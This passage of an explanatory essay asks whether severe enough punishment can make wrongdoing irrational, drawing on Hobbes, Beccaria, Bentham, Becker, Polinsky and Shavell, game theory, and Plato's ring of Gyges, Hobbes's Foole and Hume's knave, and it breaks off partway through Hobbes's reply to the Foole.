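# Can a society make wrongdoing irrational by punishing it severely enough?

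## What does the argument claim, and what must hold for it to succeed?

Deterrence is the prevention of offences by the threat of punishment. An old argument about deterrence in ethics and political philosophy holds that if a society catches offenders often enough and punishes them severely enough, harming others will be against their interests, so even someone who cares about nobody else will have reason not to do it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used a version of the argument in *Leviathan* (1651) to explain why people need a state. The Milanese reformer Cesare Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), applied it to the theory of criminal law, and in the twentieth century the economist Gary Becker modelled it mathematically. Its appeal is that it would restrain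 even people without a conscience, provided they can weigh the likely punishment against what they would gain.

Suppose Anna and Bruno are partners in the timber trade. Anna bought a load and hauled it to the coast, where Bruno sold it. He is holding the money, and if he understates the price he can keep £4,000 that belongs to her. He has no scruples about cheating her and considers only what it would cost him. There is one chance in four that Anna sees the buyer's receipt, in which case a court would take £10,000 from Bruno in all. Cheating brings in £4,000 and costs him £2,500 on average, so he cheats. If the court would take £20,000 instead, the average cost rises to £5,000, and he pays Anna her share even though his character hasn't changed.

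### The premises

Written out, the argument has six premises.

1. People pursue their own interest: they choose the option with the highest expected utility.
2. Society can discover an offence, and who committed it, with probability p.
3. Society can impose a penalty of severity f on the offender.
4. Society will impose it.
5. People know all this.
6. For the offence in question, pf is greater than g, the offender's gain.

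Therefore the offence is irrational.

An action's expected utility is the sum of the values an agent places on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If Bruno cheats, he gains g for certain and loses f with probability p, so his expected utility is g − pf higher than if he had been honest. Cheating is therefore worse for him than honesty exactly when pf > g. This inequality is the deterrence condition, and pf is the expected sanction. Because a penalty that nobody carries out takes nothing from the offender, p must be the probability that he is both discovered and punished.

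The severity f must include everything the offender loses on conviction, including the £4,000 that Bruno would have to repay. Beccaria already included "the privation of the expected advantage" in the calculation. At a detection probability of one quarter, Bruno's total loss must exceed £16,000, so the fine on top of repayment must exceed £12,000. Pounds are only a proxy for utility here. £4,000 may be worth far more than its face value to a man who needs it by Friday to save his house, and a rich man may barely mind the fine, so the same law can satisfy the condition for some people but not for others.

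A sanction is a harm that someone suffers because they broke a rule. External sanctions come from other people, who may fine the offender, speak ill of him or refuse to deal with him again, while internal sanctions, such as guilt and shame, come from his own mind. In its plain form, the argument relies on external sanctions, since those are the ones a society can set. Hobbes would have added that the harm must be no smaller than the benefit of the crime. In "Of Punishments and Rewards", the twenty-eighth chapter of *Leviathan*, he says that a smaller harm does not count as punishment. It works against obedience, because people who compare the two will accept the harm to get the benefit.

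Irrational here means contrary to the agent's own interest, as measured by expected utility, so if the other premises hold, the offence is irrational whether or not the offender works this out. Premise 1 is needed only to draw a conclusion about how he will behave. Beccaria and Hobbes, who did most to develop the argument, both had doubts about that step. Beccaria thought that people seldom commit great crimes deliberately, and that they act in a sudden passion, when the punishment seems remote. *Of Crimes, Excuses, and Extenuations*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, makes a similar concession about lust, which it describes as vehement enough to outweigh "all easy or uncertain punishments". If they were right, people could still commit murder in a society that had made it irrational.

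Hobbes and Beccaria didn't take premise 4 for granted either. Hobbes remarked that rich men commit crimes because they hope to corrupt the court or buy a pardon. Each pardon sold lowers p for the next person who can afford one. Beccaria blamed weakness and greed for the unpunished crimes that keep offenders hoping to escape punishment.

Premise 5 is needed because the agent decides according to the p and f he believes in. If he thinks detection is less likely than it is, he may offend even though the true figures satisfy the condition. Similarly, a penalty that nobody has heard of cannot deter, though it may be legal. Hobbes held that ignorance of the penalty excuses no one who knows the law. He also held that a state that has announced a small penalty may not then inflict a larger one, because the offender weighed the small one when he decided, and the law itself tempted and deceived him.

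### Wrongdoing, crime and defection

People who make this argument are usually thinking of wrongdoing, which is any act that morality condemns. But its premises are only about offences, and whoever sets the penalties decides what counts as an offence. Wrongdoing is also easy to confuse with crime, which is any act the law forbids, and with defection, which in game theory is a move that benefits the player who makes it at the other players' expense. An act can be a crime or a defection without being wrong, and many wrong acts are neither.

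Hobbes drew part of this distinction when he wrote that every crime is a sin but not every sin is a crime. In his view, a man who has resolved to steal has sinned, but no human judge can accuse him until he says or does something that reveals his intention. External sanctions can apply only to what other people can observe. Many readers would reject Hobbes's claim that every crime is a sin. Someone who hid a runaway slave when the law forbade it committed a crime, but few people today would call it wrong.

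Defection resembles wrongdoing even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard illustration, in which two people arrested for robbing a bank are held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each prisoner his freedom if he testifies against the other and the other stays silent. A prisoner defects by confessing, which lets down his partner but does not wrong the bank's customers.

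Comparing pf with g works the same way whatever act the penalty falls on. A government that catches one in four of the people who shelter fugitives, and ruins those it catches, makes sheltering fugitives irrational for most of them, but it doesn't make sheltering fugitives wrong. Bruno's act is still fraud even when the penalty is so low that committing it is rational for him. "Irrational for this agent" describes one person's balance of losses and gains under a given set of threats, and changing the threats is enough to reverse it.

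### The prisoner's dilemma with sanctions

The prisoner's dilemma shows what a sanction has to achieve when two people could both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the game by the order of four payoffs, from highest to lowest: temptation (for defecting alone), reward (for mutual cooperation), punishment (for mutual defection) and the sucker's payoff (for cooperating alone). "Punishment" here is only a name for the result of mutual defection, and nobody imposes it. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a card-game version in which a banker awards 5, 3, 1 and 0 points for the four results, in that order.

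The table gives one player's payoffs, and its last row subtracts an expected sanction, s, from every defection.

| Player's move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no sanction | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, expected sanction s | 5 − s | 1 − s |

Without a sanction, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Game theorists call such a move strictly dominant. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

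With an expected sanction of s, defecting against a cooperator brings 5 − s, which is less than the 3 from cooperating when s exceeds 2. Defecting against a defector brings 1 − s, which is less than the 0 from cooperating when s exceeds 1. A sanction above 2 therefore makes cooperation strictly dominant. Between 1 and 2, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so a player who expects cooperation will still defect. Below 1, defecting remains the best choice whatever the other player does.

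If cheating is detected with a probability of one quarter, the penalty must exceed 8 points for the expected sanction to exceed 2. Such a penalty is larger than the largest prize in the game and more than four times the 2 points a player gains by cheating a cooperator. But if the threat works, both players cooperate and receive 3 points each, so the penalty is never imposed. The only continuing burden is staying ready to detect and punish cheating.

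The prisoners' dilemma depends only on how each prisoner ranks the outcomes, such as preferring freedom to a short sentence. To set a penalty that removes the dilemma, a legislator must also estimate how strong these preferences are, and the people who hold them have every reason to understate them.

The argument also depends on which defections the law punishes. If it punishes a player only for exploiting a cooperator, the penalty reduces the payoff of 5 for doing so but leaves the payoff of 1 for mutual defection unchanged. A player who expects the other to defect then still does better by defecting, however large the penalty. A large enough penalty makes mutual cooperation stable, but mutual defection remains stable too, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If the law punishes every defection heavily enough, cooperating is the best choice whatever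 the other player does, so the players don't need to trust each other.

Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma*, found the same contrast in a repeated version of the game. His model pairs players at random. Some always defect, and the others play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's last move. He set the four payoffs at 8, 6, 4 and 2 and gave each round a one in four chance of being the last. With no penalty, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection only if over a third of the population plays it. A penalty for exploiting a cooperator lowers that threshold to about 14 per cent if it wipes out the exploiter's payoff, but no penalty of this kind can lower it to zero. A large enough charge on defectors, whomever they meet, can reduce the threshold to zero.

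Kangas reads the threshold as the share of the population that goes on defecting. His model supports a weaker claim, because he also shows that the threshold is a tipping point above which cooperation spreads to everyone and below which it dies out. He also assumes perfect monitoring (p = 1), which is the hardest assumption for real societies to meet.

### Hobbes, Beccaria and Bentham

Hobbes came to the argument through a problem about promises. When two people agree to an exchange, whoever must perform first has no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes wrote that covenants "without the sword" are "but words". Anna was in this position when she hauled the timber. In the example above, she gets 3 if Bruno pays her, 0 if he keeps the money and 1 if she stays at home. Unless Bruno expects to lose more than 2 by cheating, she should stay at home, and then neither earns anything from the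 trade.

Hobbes considered one alternative to fear, a pride in keeping one's word, but set it aside because it is "too rarely found to be presumed on". He concluded that before anyone can speak of just and unjust, some power must hold people to their agreements by threatening a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking them. This is nearly the deterrence condition, but it omits the probability of punishment. Hobbes wrote about the hope of impunity elsewhere in the book, but his formula compares f with g as though every offender were certain to be punished.

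Beccaria held that deterrence was the sole purpose of punishment, and later writers usually sum up his account of how it works in terms of certainty, promptness and severity. He put certainty before severity because the hope of escaping a terrible punishment dispels the fear of it, while a small punishment that people cannot escape frightens them reliably. He wanted punishment to be prompt because the mind links two ideas more firmly when little time separates them, so the thought of a tempting crime would immediately bring its penalty to mind. In his view, a punishment need only be severe enough for its harm to outweigh the good that the offender expects from the crime, after allowing for how certain the punishment is. He called any further severity superfluous and "therefore tyrannical".

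Beccaria closed his treatise by saying that a punishment should be public, speedy, necessary, proportionate to the crime, fixed by law and the least that the circumstances allow (quoted in Harcourt, 2013, *Beccaria's On Crimes and Punishments*). This gives little support to anyone who hopes to make up for poor detection with savage penalties. Halving the probability of punishment, p, and doubling its severity, f, leaves the product pf unchanged, but Beccaria thought this a bad exchange. The product also leaves out delay, which he wanted to keep short. Whether real offenders behave as the formula implies or as Beccaria supposed is an empirical question.

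In the third chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham listed four sources of the pain an offender may suffer. He called them sanctions, which he defined as sources of pleasure or pain that give binding force to a rule. The physical sanction works through the ordinary course of nature. The political sanction comes from judges and officials acting for the state. The moral sanction, which he also called the popular one, comes from whoever happens to deal with the offender, each following his own inclination. The religious sanction comes from God, in this life or another.

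In Bentham's example, a man's house burns down, and the same loss falls under a different sanction depending on its cause. It is a punishment of the physical sanction if he left a candle alight, of the political sanction if a magistrate ordered the burning, of the moral sanction if his neighbours disliked his character and would not help put the fire out, and of the religious sanction if God sent the fire for his sins. Bentham uses "sanction" more widely than the definition given earlier, since he includes rewards and natural consequences. He does not list guilt separately from the dread of God.

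The list matters for f because a convicted cheat may pay his fine and then find that nobody will trade with him, so the whole penalty can be much larger than the legal one. It can also be smaller. Bentham warned the legislator that the moral and religious sanctions would be either his rivals or his allies, and that he would miscalculate if he left them out. Hobbes had described a case where they were rivals. Where people lived in small families, he wrote, robbery was a trade, and the greater the spoils the greater the honour. Among such people the honour adds to g, so a fine that would stop a shopkeeper may not stop them.

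### Three strengths of the thesis

Every society makes some wrongdoing irrational for some people. For example, few people would gain by snatching a purse inside a police station. The dispute is over how far this can extend, and we can distinguish three positions.

- The modest thesis: a society can make most offences unprofitable for most people.
- The broad thesis: it can make every offence unprofitable for most people.
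- The universal thesis: it can make every offence unprofitable for everyone.

The theses need very different refutations. Exceptions, however striking, do not refute the modest thesis. An opponent would have to show that the typical gains from wrongdoing, from shoplifting to tax fraud, exceed any expected sanction that a society could realistically bring about.

One kind of offence is enough to refute the broad thesis, provided that most people would profit by it. The obvious candidate is an offence that nobody can detect, as in Plato's story of the ring of Gyges. Since p is zero, the expected penalty is also zero and cannot exceed the gain. An offence committed in the open can have the same result if it leaves the offender too powerful to punish, as seizing a kingdom may. The Foole, the doubter whom Hobbes set out to answer, raises this case. Another candidate is an offence whose gain is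 too big for any penalty to match. Beccaria observed that there is a limit to how much a person can suffer, however great the crime.

The universal thesis, that severe enough punishment makes wrongdoing irrational for everyone, can be refuted by a single counterexample, such as a dying man with no property who wants revenge on an enemy. People too honourable to offend are not counterexamples. Hobbes allowed that "some generous natures" keep the law without fear, but although the penalty isn't what stops them, crime would still leave them worse off. It is unclear whether Hobbes himself held the universal thesis. He wanted a power that would compel men "equally", which sounds universal, but he relied on fear rather than pride because of what motivates most people, which suggests a claim about most people only.

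The modest thesis, that punishment can make most offences against most people's interests, is enough for many of a legislator's purposes, since a country where this is true is a tolerable place to live. But the argument's philosophical aim is to prove to a selfish man that he always has reason to deal justly with others, and this requires the universal thesis. Facts about most people and most offences don't show that he has reason to pass up the particular opportunity he has now.

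## How severe must a penalty be, and is there a ceiling?

Dividing both sides of the deterrence condition by p shows that the penalty f must exceed g/p. If an offence is worth £500 to the offender, the penalty must cost him more than £1,000 when the police catch half of all offenders, and more than £500,000 when they catch one in a thousand. Bentham advised legislators to make a punishment more severe the less certain it is. As p falls towards zero, the required penalty grows without limit, so it can exceed everything the offender has to lose.

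### Becker's model of the offender

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers him more expected utility than he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Y is the offender's income from the offence, counting its pleasures as well as its money. The punishment, f, is also measured in money, so a prison term is counted as the sum that the offender would find equally bad to lose. U converts income into utility. The offender has Y if he escapes conviction and Y − f if he is convicted.

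Raising p makes the worse outcome more likely, so expected utility falls at a rate of U(Y) − U(Y − f). Raising f makes that outcome worse, so expected utility falls at a rate of pU′(Y − f), where U′ is the utility of one more pound. Both results assume only that the offender prefers more money to less.

Which of the two matters more depends on his attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average result of a gamble. A risk-averse person would accept a lower average to avoid gambling, and a risk-preferring person would accept a lower average for the chance to gamble. Suppose an offender has £10,000, including any gain from the offence, and faces one of three threats, each of which would cost him £2,500 on average. The table shows what share of his utility he loses on average under each threat if utility is the square root of his money (risk-averse), the money itself (risk-neutral)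 or its square (risk-preferring).

| Threat | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-preferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain fine of £2,500 | 13.4% | 25% | 43.8% |
| One chance in two of a £5,000 fine | 14.6% | 25% | 37.5% |
| One chance in four of a £10,000 fine | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The risk-averse offender fears the rare but ruinous fine most, because each further pound he loses hurts him more than the last. A one per cent increase in f therefore deters him more than a one per cent increase in p. The order is reversed for the risk-preferring offender, and only the risk-neutral one fears the three threats equally. The deterrence condition holds for all three offenders, but pounds are an accurate proxy for utility only for the risk-neutral one.

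Beccaria thought certainty more effective than severity, and Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly agree. In Becker's model, if certainty deters more than severity, then offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face, and the marginal offender earns less from crime, on average, than he could from safer lawful work. So an offence can lose money on average and still be rational for someone who likes risk.

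Another explanation doesn't depend on a taste for gambling. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, pointed out that the tenth year of a prison sentence may add less to its disutility than the first. Much of the stigma comes with going to prison at all, the early years may be the most brutal, and people give less weight to years further off. An offender who sees prison this way will fear a certain two years more than a 50% chance of four.

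### Why Becker did not aim at complete deterrence

Becker thought the argument could very nearly succeed. If deterrence were the only aim, he wrote, a society could raise the probability of conviction, p, close to 1 and set the punishment, f, above the gain from the offence, and this would reduce offences "almost at will". When p is nearly 1, a fine of a little over £500 is enough to deter someone who would gain £500 from an offence, so the penalties would not have to be savage.

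He rejected the aim because of what it would cost. Catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries. By the figures Becker used, the United States spent over $3 billion on police and courts in 1965, and about $2,000 for each person it arrested for a major felony. Punishment can be expensive too. A fine costs society almost nothing, because what the offender loses someone else receives, but prison harms the offender and also has to be staffed and built. Becker therefore asked which p and f would minimise the total loss

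L = D + C + bpfO.

Here D is the net damage from offences, C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and O is the number of offences. The last term is the cost of punishing offenders, where b is about zero for fines and greater than 1 for prison. Past some point, preventing another offence costs more than the offence does. Fleury (2019) summarises the result in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* by saying that there is an optimal amount of crime.

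This is a reason for a society not to make every offence irrational, but it leaves open whether the society could. A low p gives a selfish man the same reason to steal whether the police could never have caught him or the treasury decided not to pay for more police. Becker said that if enforcement were free, and every offence did more harm to others than good to the offender, the best policy would be to set punishments high enough to eliminate offences altogether.

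### The maximal fine

Detecting offenders is expensive, while fining them is cheap. If offenders are risk-neutral, they respond only to the expected fine, pf, where p is the probability of punishment and f is the size of the fine. A society can therefore save money by cutting p and raising f in proportion, and still deter as many people as before. Becker observed that, under these assumptions, the cheapest policy is to bring p as close to zero as possible and raise f to match.

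Polinsky and Shavell added the limit that nobody can pay a fine, f, larger than his wealth, w. In their model, each offence does harm h to others and gives the offender a gain, g, which varies from person to person. The authority spends e on enforcement, which gives a detection probability of p(e), and a person offends if g is greater than the expected fine, p(e)f. Welfare is the offenders' gains minus the harm they do and the enforcement spending.

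Suppose the fine is smaller than the offender's wealth, w. The authority can raise the fine to w and cut enforcement spending until the expected fine, p(e)f, returns to its original level. The same people offend, so the gains and harms are unchanged, but the authority spends less. The best fine therefore takes everything the offender has.

Carl likes to hunt in a nature reserve where hunting is illegal. A day's poaching gives him pleasure worth £500 to him, but no money towards a fine, and he owns £20,000. If the wardens catch one poacher in ten, a fine of more than £5,000 will deter him. If the fine is his entire £20,000, they need to catch only slightly more than one in forty, so the reserve can dismiss most of its wardens. At exactly one in forty, the risk of losing everything he owns balances the pleasure of the hunt, and below that rate no fine can deter him. If they catch one in a hundred,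 for example, the fine would have to exceed £50,000, which he doesn't have.

So fines can deter a risk-neutral person only if p is greater than g/w. The maximal-fine policy saves money by lowering p towards that limit, but the limit is higher for people who own less. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that everyone is equally rich. If the reserve sets p at 3 per cent to deter Carl, his expected fine is £600 and he stays at home, but his neighbour, who owns £5,000, faces an expected fine of only £150 and goes hunting.

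Risk aversion weakens the case for maximal fines, even though it makes people easier to deter. In the table above, an even chance of a £5,000 fine reduces the risk-averse offender's utility by 14.6 per cent. A £10,000 fine would reduce it by the same amount if its probability were only 14.6 per cent. The two threats deter equally well, but the state collects an average of £2,500 from each offender with the smaller fine and £1,464 with the larger one. The larger fine raises less because the risk itself is a burden on offenders, and taxpayers have to make up the difference. Polinsky and Shavell showed that if offenders dislike risk enough, this loss can outweigh the saving on police, and the best fine is then below the maximum.

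The objection depends on some people continuing to offend, because only offenders risk a fine unless courts convict innocent people by mistake. If a threat deterred everyone, as in the argument's ideal case, even very risk-averse people would lose nothing by it. Risk aversion would also lower the detection probability needed to deter Carl. If his utility is the square root of his wealth, a £20,000 fine deters him at any probability above about 1.3 per cent, roughly half the figure for a risk-neutral man.

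### Why some underdeterrence is optimal

Polinsky and Shavell found that even with the largest possible fine, it is best to leave some harmful offences undeterred. Suppose every poacher does £500 of harm and can be fined everything he owns, which is £20,000. If the chance of being caught, p, is 2.5 per cent, the expected fine equals the harm. If the reserve cuts its patrols until p is 2.4 per cent, the expected fine falls to £480, and people who gain between £480 and £500 from poaching start to do it. Each does £500 of harm but gains nearly as much, so society loses less than £20 per offence, while saving on wardens' wages. For a small enough cut, the saving is always larger than the loss. The cuts should continue until saving one more pound on patrols would add a pound of net harm from new offences.

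This calculation counts Carl's pleasure in poaching as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledged that some economists refuse to count the gains from crime, and that leaving them out would justify more deterrence, perhaps even complete deterrence. They want the expected sanction to be close to the harm, so that people offend only when they gain more than others lose. Making wrongdoing irrational for everyone would instead require an expected sanction greater than the largest gain anyone gets from offending.

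Governments seem to fall far short of both targets. In 1995, according to Polinsky and Shavell, the American tax authorities audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns and usually added a penalty of 20 per cent to the tax they recovered. A dollar of unpaid tax therefore cost the taxpayer about two cents on average. If audits were the only danger, evasion would stay profitable for a risk-neutral taxpayer until being caught cost him about $59 for every dollar evaded. Most taxpayers could afford that on small sums, so for many ordinary offences the ceiling on fines is far above the fines governments impose.

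### Offenders who cannot pay

The ceiling is much lower for poorer offenders. A person is judgment-proof if he cannot pay the penalty the law would impose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied how this affects the care people take to avoid accidentally injuring others. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly as he would a $30,000 one, because he cannot lose more than he has. In Shavell's model, people who must pay for any harm they cause take no care if their assets are below a certain level, and above that level they take more care the more they own. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. A power company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, since it would never have to pay more than the $100 million.

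A negligence rule gives people with limited wealth a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a person must pay for the harm he causes however careful he was, so taking care only makes it less likely that he will have to pay. Under a negligence rule, he owes nothing if he took proper care. Shavell showed that some people will therefore take proper care under this rule even though they could not pay for the harm they might do. Below some level of wealth, however, the negligence rule also fails to induce proper care.

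Shavell considered several remedies. The law can require people to buy liability insurance before they do anything dangerous. If the insurer can see how careful they are, it will charge careless people more. If it can't, insured people may take less care than before, because they no longer risk losing even their own assets. The law can also make employers or parent companies pay, or allow only people with a minimum amount of assets to take part in the activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such asset requirements may wrongly shut out people who own little.

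These remedies work better for accidents than for deliberate wrongdoing. Nobody can make burglars take out insurance, and a policy that paid Carl's fines would remove his reason to stop poaching. Becker suggested letting offenders pay by instalments, which would let courts collect from their future earnings. But many of the people the criminal law most needs to deter have low earnings too. Polinsky and Shavell cite government figures showing that almost half of American jail inmates reported an income of under $600 in the month before their arrest.

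### Prison and death

Prison can punish even a person who has no money, which is why Shavell listed criminal punishment among his remedies. Polinsky and Shavell argued that a society should fine an offender as much as he can pay before imprisoning him, because prison costs more. They wrote d(s) for the disutility of a sentence of length s, with life imprisonment as the longest possible sentence. A prison term deters a person if p times d(s) exceeds the gain g, so even a life sentence cannot deter an offence whose gain exceeds p times the disutility of life in prison.

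When few offenders are caught, that limit is lower than it sounds. In Becker's figures for 1960, only 2.4 per cent of American burglaries led to imprisonment, though the count left out many juveniles. Burglars in state prisons served about two years before their first release, so the expected time in prison for a burglary was about 18 days. If every imprisoned burglar had served forty years, the expected time would still have been less than a year.

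A life sentence also varies in severity from person to person, although Polinsky and Shavell assume that it doesn't. It may take sixty years from a man of twenty and only five from a man of eighty. Becker similarly noted that the cost of a given sentence includes the earnings a prisoner forgoes, so in money terms it is usually smaller for people who earn little.

The value people put on their remaining lives limits how much a death penalty can deter them, just as their wealth limits how much a fine can. Suppose Carl regards his own death as being as bad as losing £2 million. If he were certain to be executed, the penalty would deter him from any offence worth less than £2 million to him, but if the chance of detection were one in ten thousand, it would deter him only from offences worth less than £200.

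### People whom no penalty can reach

The state can take very little from some people. A man with a month to live loses at most a month of life if he is executed. If a trial takes a year, he could shoot his enemy in front of a policeman and his chance of being punished would still be almost zero, because he would die before he was sentenced.

Others have long lives ahead of them but already live so badly that prison would be little worse. For someone sleeping outdoors in winter, a cell may even be an improvement, in which case f is negative and catching more offenders like him would encourage them. The severity of a punishment is the difference between the offender's life with it and his life without it, so a society can make prison a more severe punishment for a destitute man by giving him a home, without making prison itself any harsher. That won't help with a man who already faces the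 heaviest penalty for an earlier crime, because he can commit another without being punished any more, which is the problem of marginal deterrence.

Other people have a great deal to lose but care more about the act than about their lives. An assassin may be willing to die for his cause, and a father may be willing to die to kill his son's murderer. For them, g is greater than the value of everything they would lose by execution, so the death penalty fails even when p is 1.

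The killing is rational by the standard of expected utility, which measures how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, whatever his reasons. The father prefers dying with his son avenged to living with the murderer at large. If his interest includes only benefits to himself, the threat does make the killing irrational, because he ends up dead and gains nothing he will live to enjoy. But if the argument excludes preferences like his, it no longer covers everyone who weighs losses against gains. A ruler might stop the father by threatening what he loves more than his life, such as his other children, but this wouldn't work on a man who has nobody left to love.

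Steep discounters are people who give little weight to the future. Wang and Pei (2019), in *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime*, modelled them with hyperbolic discounting, in which a harm t years away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full weight. The discount rate, k, is zero for someone who cares as much about the future as about the present. If k is 1, a harm one year away counts half as much as the same harm today.

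Wang and Pei used this to calculate the disutility of a prison term. Let r be the disutility of a year in prison at full weight, t the delay before the sentence begins and τ its length. To impose a total disutility of u₀, as the offender sees it when he decides, the sentence must be

τ = (e^(ku₀/r) − 1)(1/k + t).

The necessary sentence grows roughly exponentially with the discount rate, k. If deterring someone takes a disutility equal to five undiscounted years in prison, and the sentence begins after a year, then a five-year sentence is enough for someone with a k of zero. The sentence must be about 10 years at a k of 0.2, 34 years at 0.5, and 295 years at 1. Even a life sentence is too short to deter someone with a k of 1, even if he is young and certain to go to prison.

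The dying and the fanatical may be rare, in which case they refute only the universal thesis, but people who steeply discount the future could be common enough to threaten the weaker theses. Wang and Pei surveyed 207 people and found a cluster who did not discount at all, with progressively fewer people at higher rates. A sample of that size is weak evidence about the extremes, and people who answer surveys may not resemble burglars. Becker supposed that young offenders and insane ones are less affected than others by future consequences. His model implies that a society should punish less, rather than harder, where punishment is costly and has little effect.

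### Can a society always devise a worse penalty?

A defender of the argument may reply that these limits apply only to familiar punishments, and that a society can always devise a worse one. If 34 years in prison isn't enough, it can make the prison harsher. Wang and Pei noted that harsher conditions, unlike longer sentences, cost the state very little. In their formula, doubling r reduces the 295-year sentence to about 22 years, so the reply has some force. But they also noted that making prison as unpleasant as possible makes sense only if the prisoner's welfare counts for nothing.

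Whether the reply succeeds in general depends on whether there is a limit to how bad a punishment can be for the person punished. Suppose first that there is no limit. Then for any gain g and any detection probability p above zero, some penalty is worse than losing g/p. If the wardens catch one poacher in a million, Carl must face a penalty as bad for him as losing £500 million, and such a penalty exists if there is no limit. The same reasoning applies to the assassin, because his gain is large but finite.

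If there is a limit, M, to how severe a penalty can be, an offence pays whenever p is less than g/M, whatever the state threatens. If the worst possible penalty is as bad for Carl as losing £5 million, he will go poaching whenever the wardens catch fewer than one poacher in ten thousand.

It is much more plausible that the severity of punishment has a limit than that it doesn't. A human body can feel only so much pain before it loses consciousness or dies. Making a punishment last longer doesn't remove the limit for everyone, even if the punishment could last forever. Someone who counts each year of suffering as three-quarters as bad as the year before would consider endless imprisonment no worse than four years that each counted as much as the first.

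People's ordinary choices also suggest that they don't regard death as infinitely bad. If they did, nobody would cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2010), in *Hang 'em with probability zero*, compare the threat of a severe but very unlikely punishment with the risks drivers take when they use a mobile phone or don't wear a seat belt. These drivers accept a small chance of death for a small convenience. This counts against the idea that a terrible enough threat will work however small its probability, though it doesn't prove that nothing is worse than death.

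However, such a driver may not be weighing the risk at all. He may treat a very small probability as zero, in which case no increase in the penalty would change what he does. In another paper, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2010) argued that the policy of combining the severest punishment with the lowest probability of punishment does not fit the evidence about how people behave. They also showed that the policy is still optimal under two leading alternatives to expected utility theory, so replacing that theory isn't enough to explain the mismatch. If people ignore small risks, severe but unlikely penalties will fail to deter them even from irrational offences.

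Even without a limit on suffering, the reply works only if p stays constant as f rises. For every penalty, there is a detection probability below which the offence is worth committing, and raising the penalty can itself lower p. Polinsky and Shavell mention that juries may be less willing to convict when sanctions are high, and that offenders may try harder to avoid detection. If making a penalty ten times worse reduces p to a twentieth of what it was, the expected sanction falls by half.

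## Can wrongdoing that nobody detects be made irrational?

If nobody can detect an offence, its expected punishment is zero, however severe the penalty. Does a self-interested person who expects to escape detection have any reason not to harm others? Plato, Hobbes and Hume posed the best-known versions of this question.

### The ring, the Foole and the knave

In the second book of Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He claims that both would act alike, because anyone would take other people's goods if he could do so safely.

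The story supports Glaucon's theory of why people have laws. He says that the best thing for anyone is to wrong others without being punished, and the worst is to suffer wrongs without being able to take revenge. Most people lack the power to do the first and avoid the second, so they settle for a compromise in which nobody wrongs anybody. Someone who finds the ring gains that power and no longer needs the compromise.

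Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, points out that although the ring made the shepherd invisible, an assassin could still have killed him. He would have been safer robbing people unseen and keeping his good name. Vanderschraaf adds that real offenders, such as a masked robber on a dark street or a thief with a stolen card number, can come close to having the ring's power.

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes introduces a doubter who has no ring, the Foole, while discussing covenants, which are agreements that at least one party will carry out later. The Foole says there is no such thing as justice. He argues that everyone has to look after himself, so breaking a covenant is not against reason when it benefits the person who breaks it. The best opportunity to break one comes when the other party has already done her share, as Anna has when Bruno is holding the money from her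 timber.

Hume's version, in the ninth section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is harder to answer. His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is a good general policy and nearly always follows it, making an exception only when a dishonest act would add a lot to his fortune without doing much damage to society. Telling him that a good reputation is valuable won't persuade him, because he already knows this and protects his own. Hume admitted that he would find it hard to convince anyone who thought the knave's reasoning needed an answer.

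### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes thought that he could refute the Foole. His reply has five steps.

1. Whether an act is reasonable depends on what the agent could expect when he chose it, and a lucky result doesn't make a bad choice reasonable.
2. Where no common power protects people, nobody can survive by his own strength, so everyone needs allies.
3. Someone who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. A group that knew this would accept him or keep him only by mistake.
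4. Nobody can reasonably rely on other people's mistakes for his safety.
5. If the group throws him out, he perishes. Breaking the covenant was therefore against his own interest.

The reply is strong when the cheating can be discovered. Suppose Anna will tell every merchant on the coast if she finds out that Bruno has cheated her, and the lost trade will cost him £200,000 over his lifetime. If she has a one in four chance of finding out, cheating costs him £50,000 on average and brings in £4,000.

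Now suppose the buyer has died, his papers have burned, and Bruno reasonably puts the risk at 1 per cent. The average cost falls to £2,000, so cheating pays. Hobbes's first step now supports Bruno, who has good reason to expect success. Even if Anna learned the truth through a freak accident, his choice would still have been reasonable when he made it. The fourth step doesn't help Hobbes either. Merchants who keep trading with Bruno don't know about the fraud, and he can rely on that because the evidence is gone.

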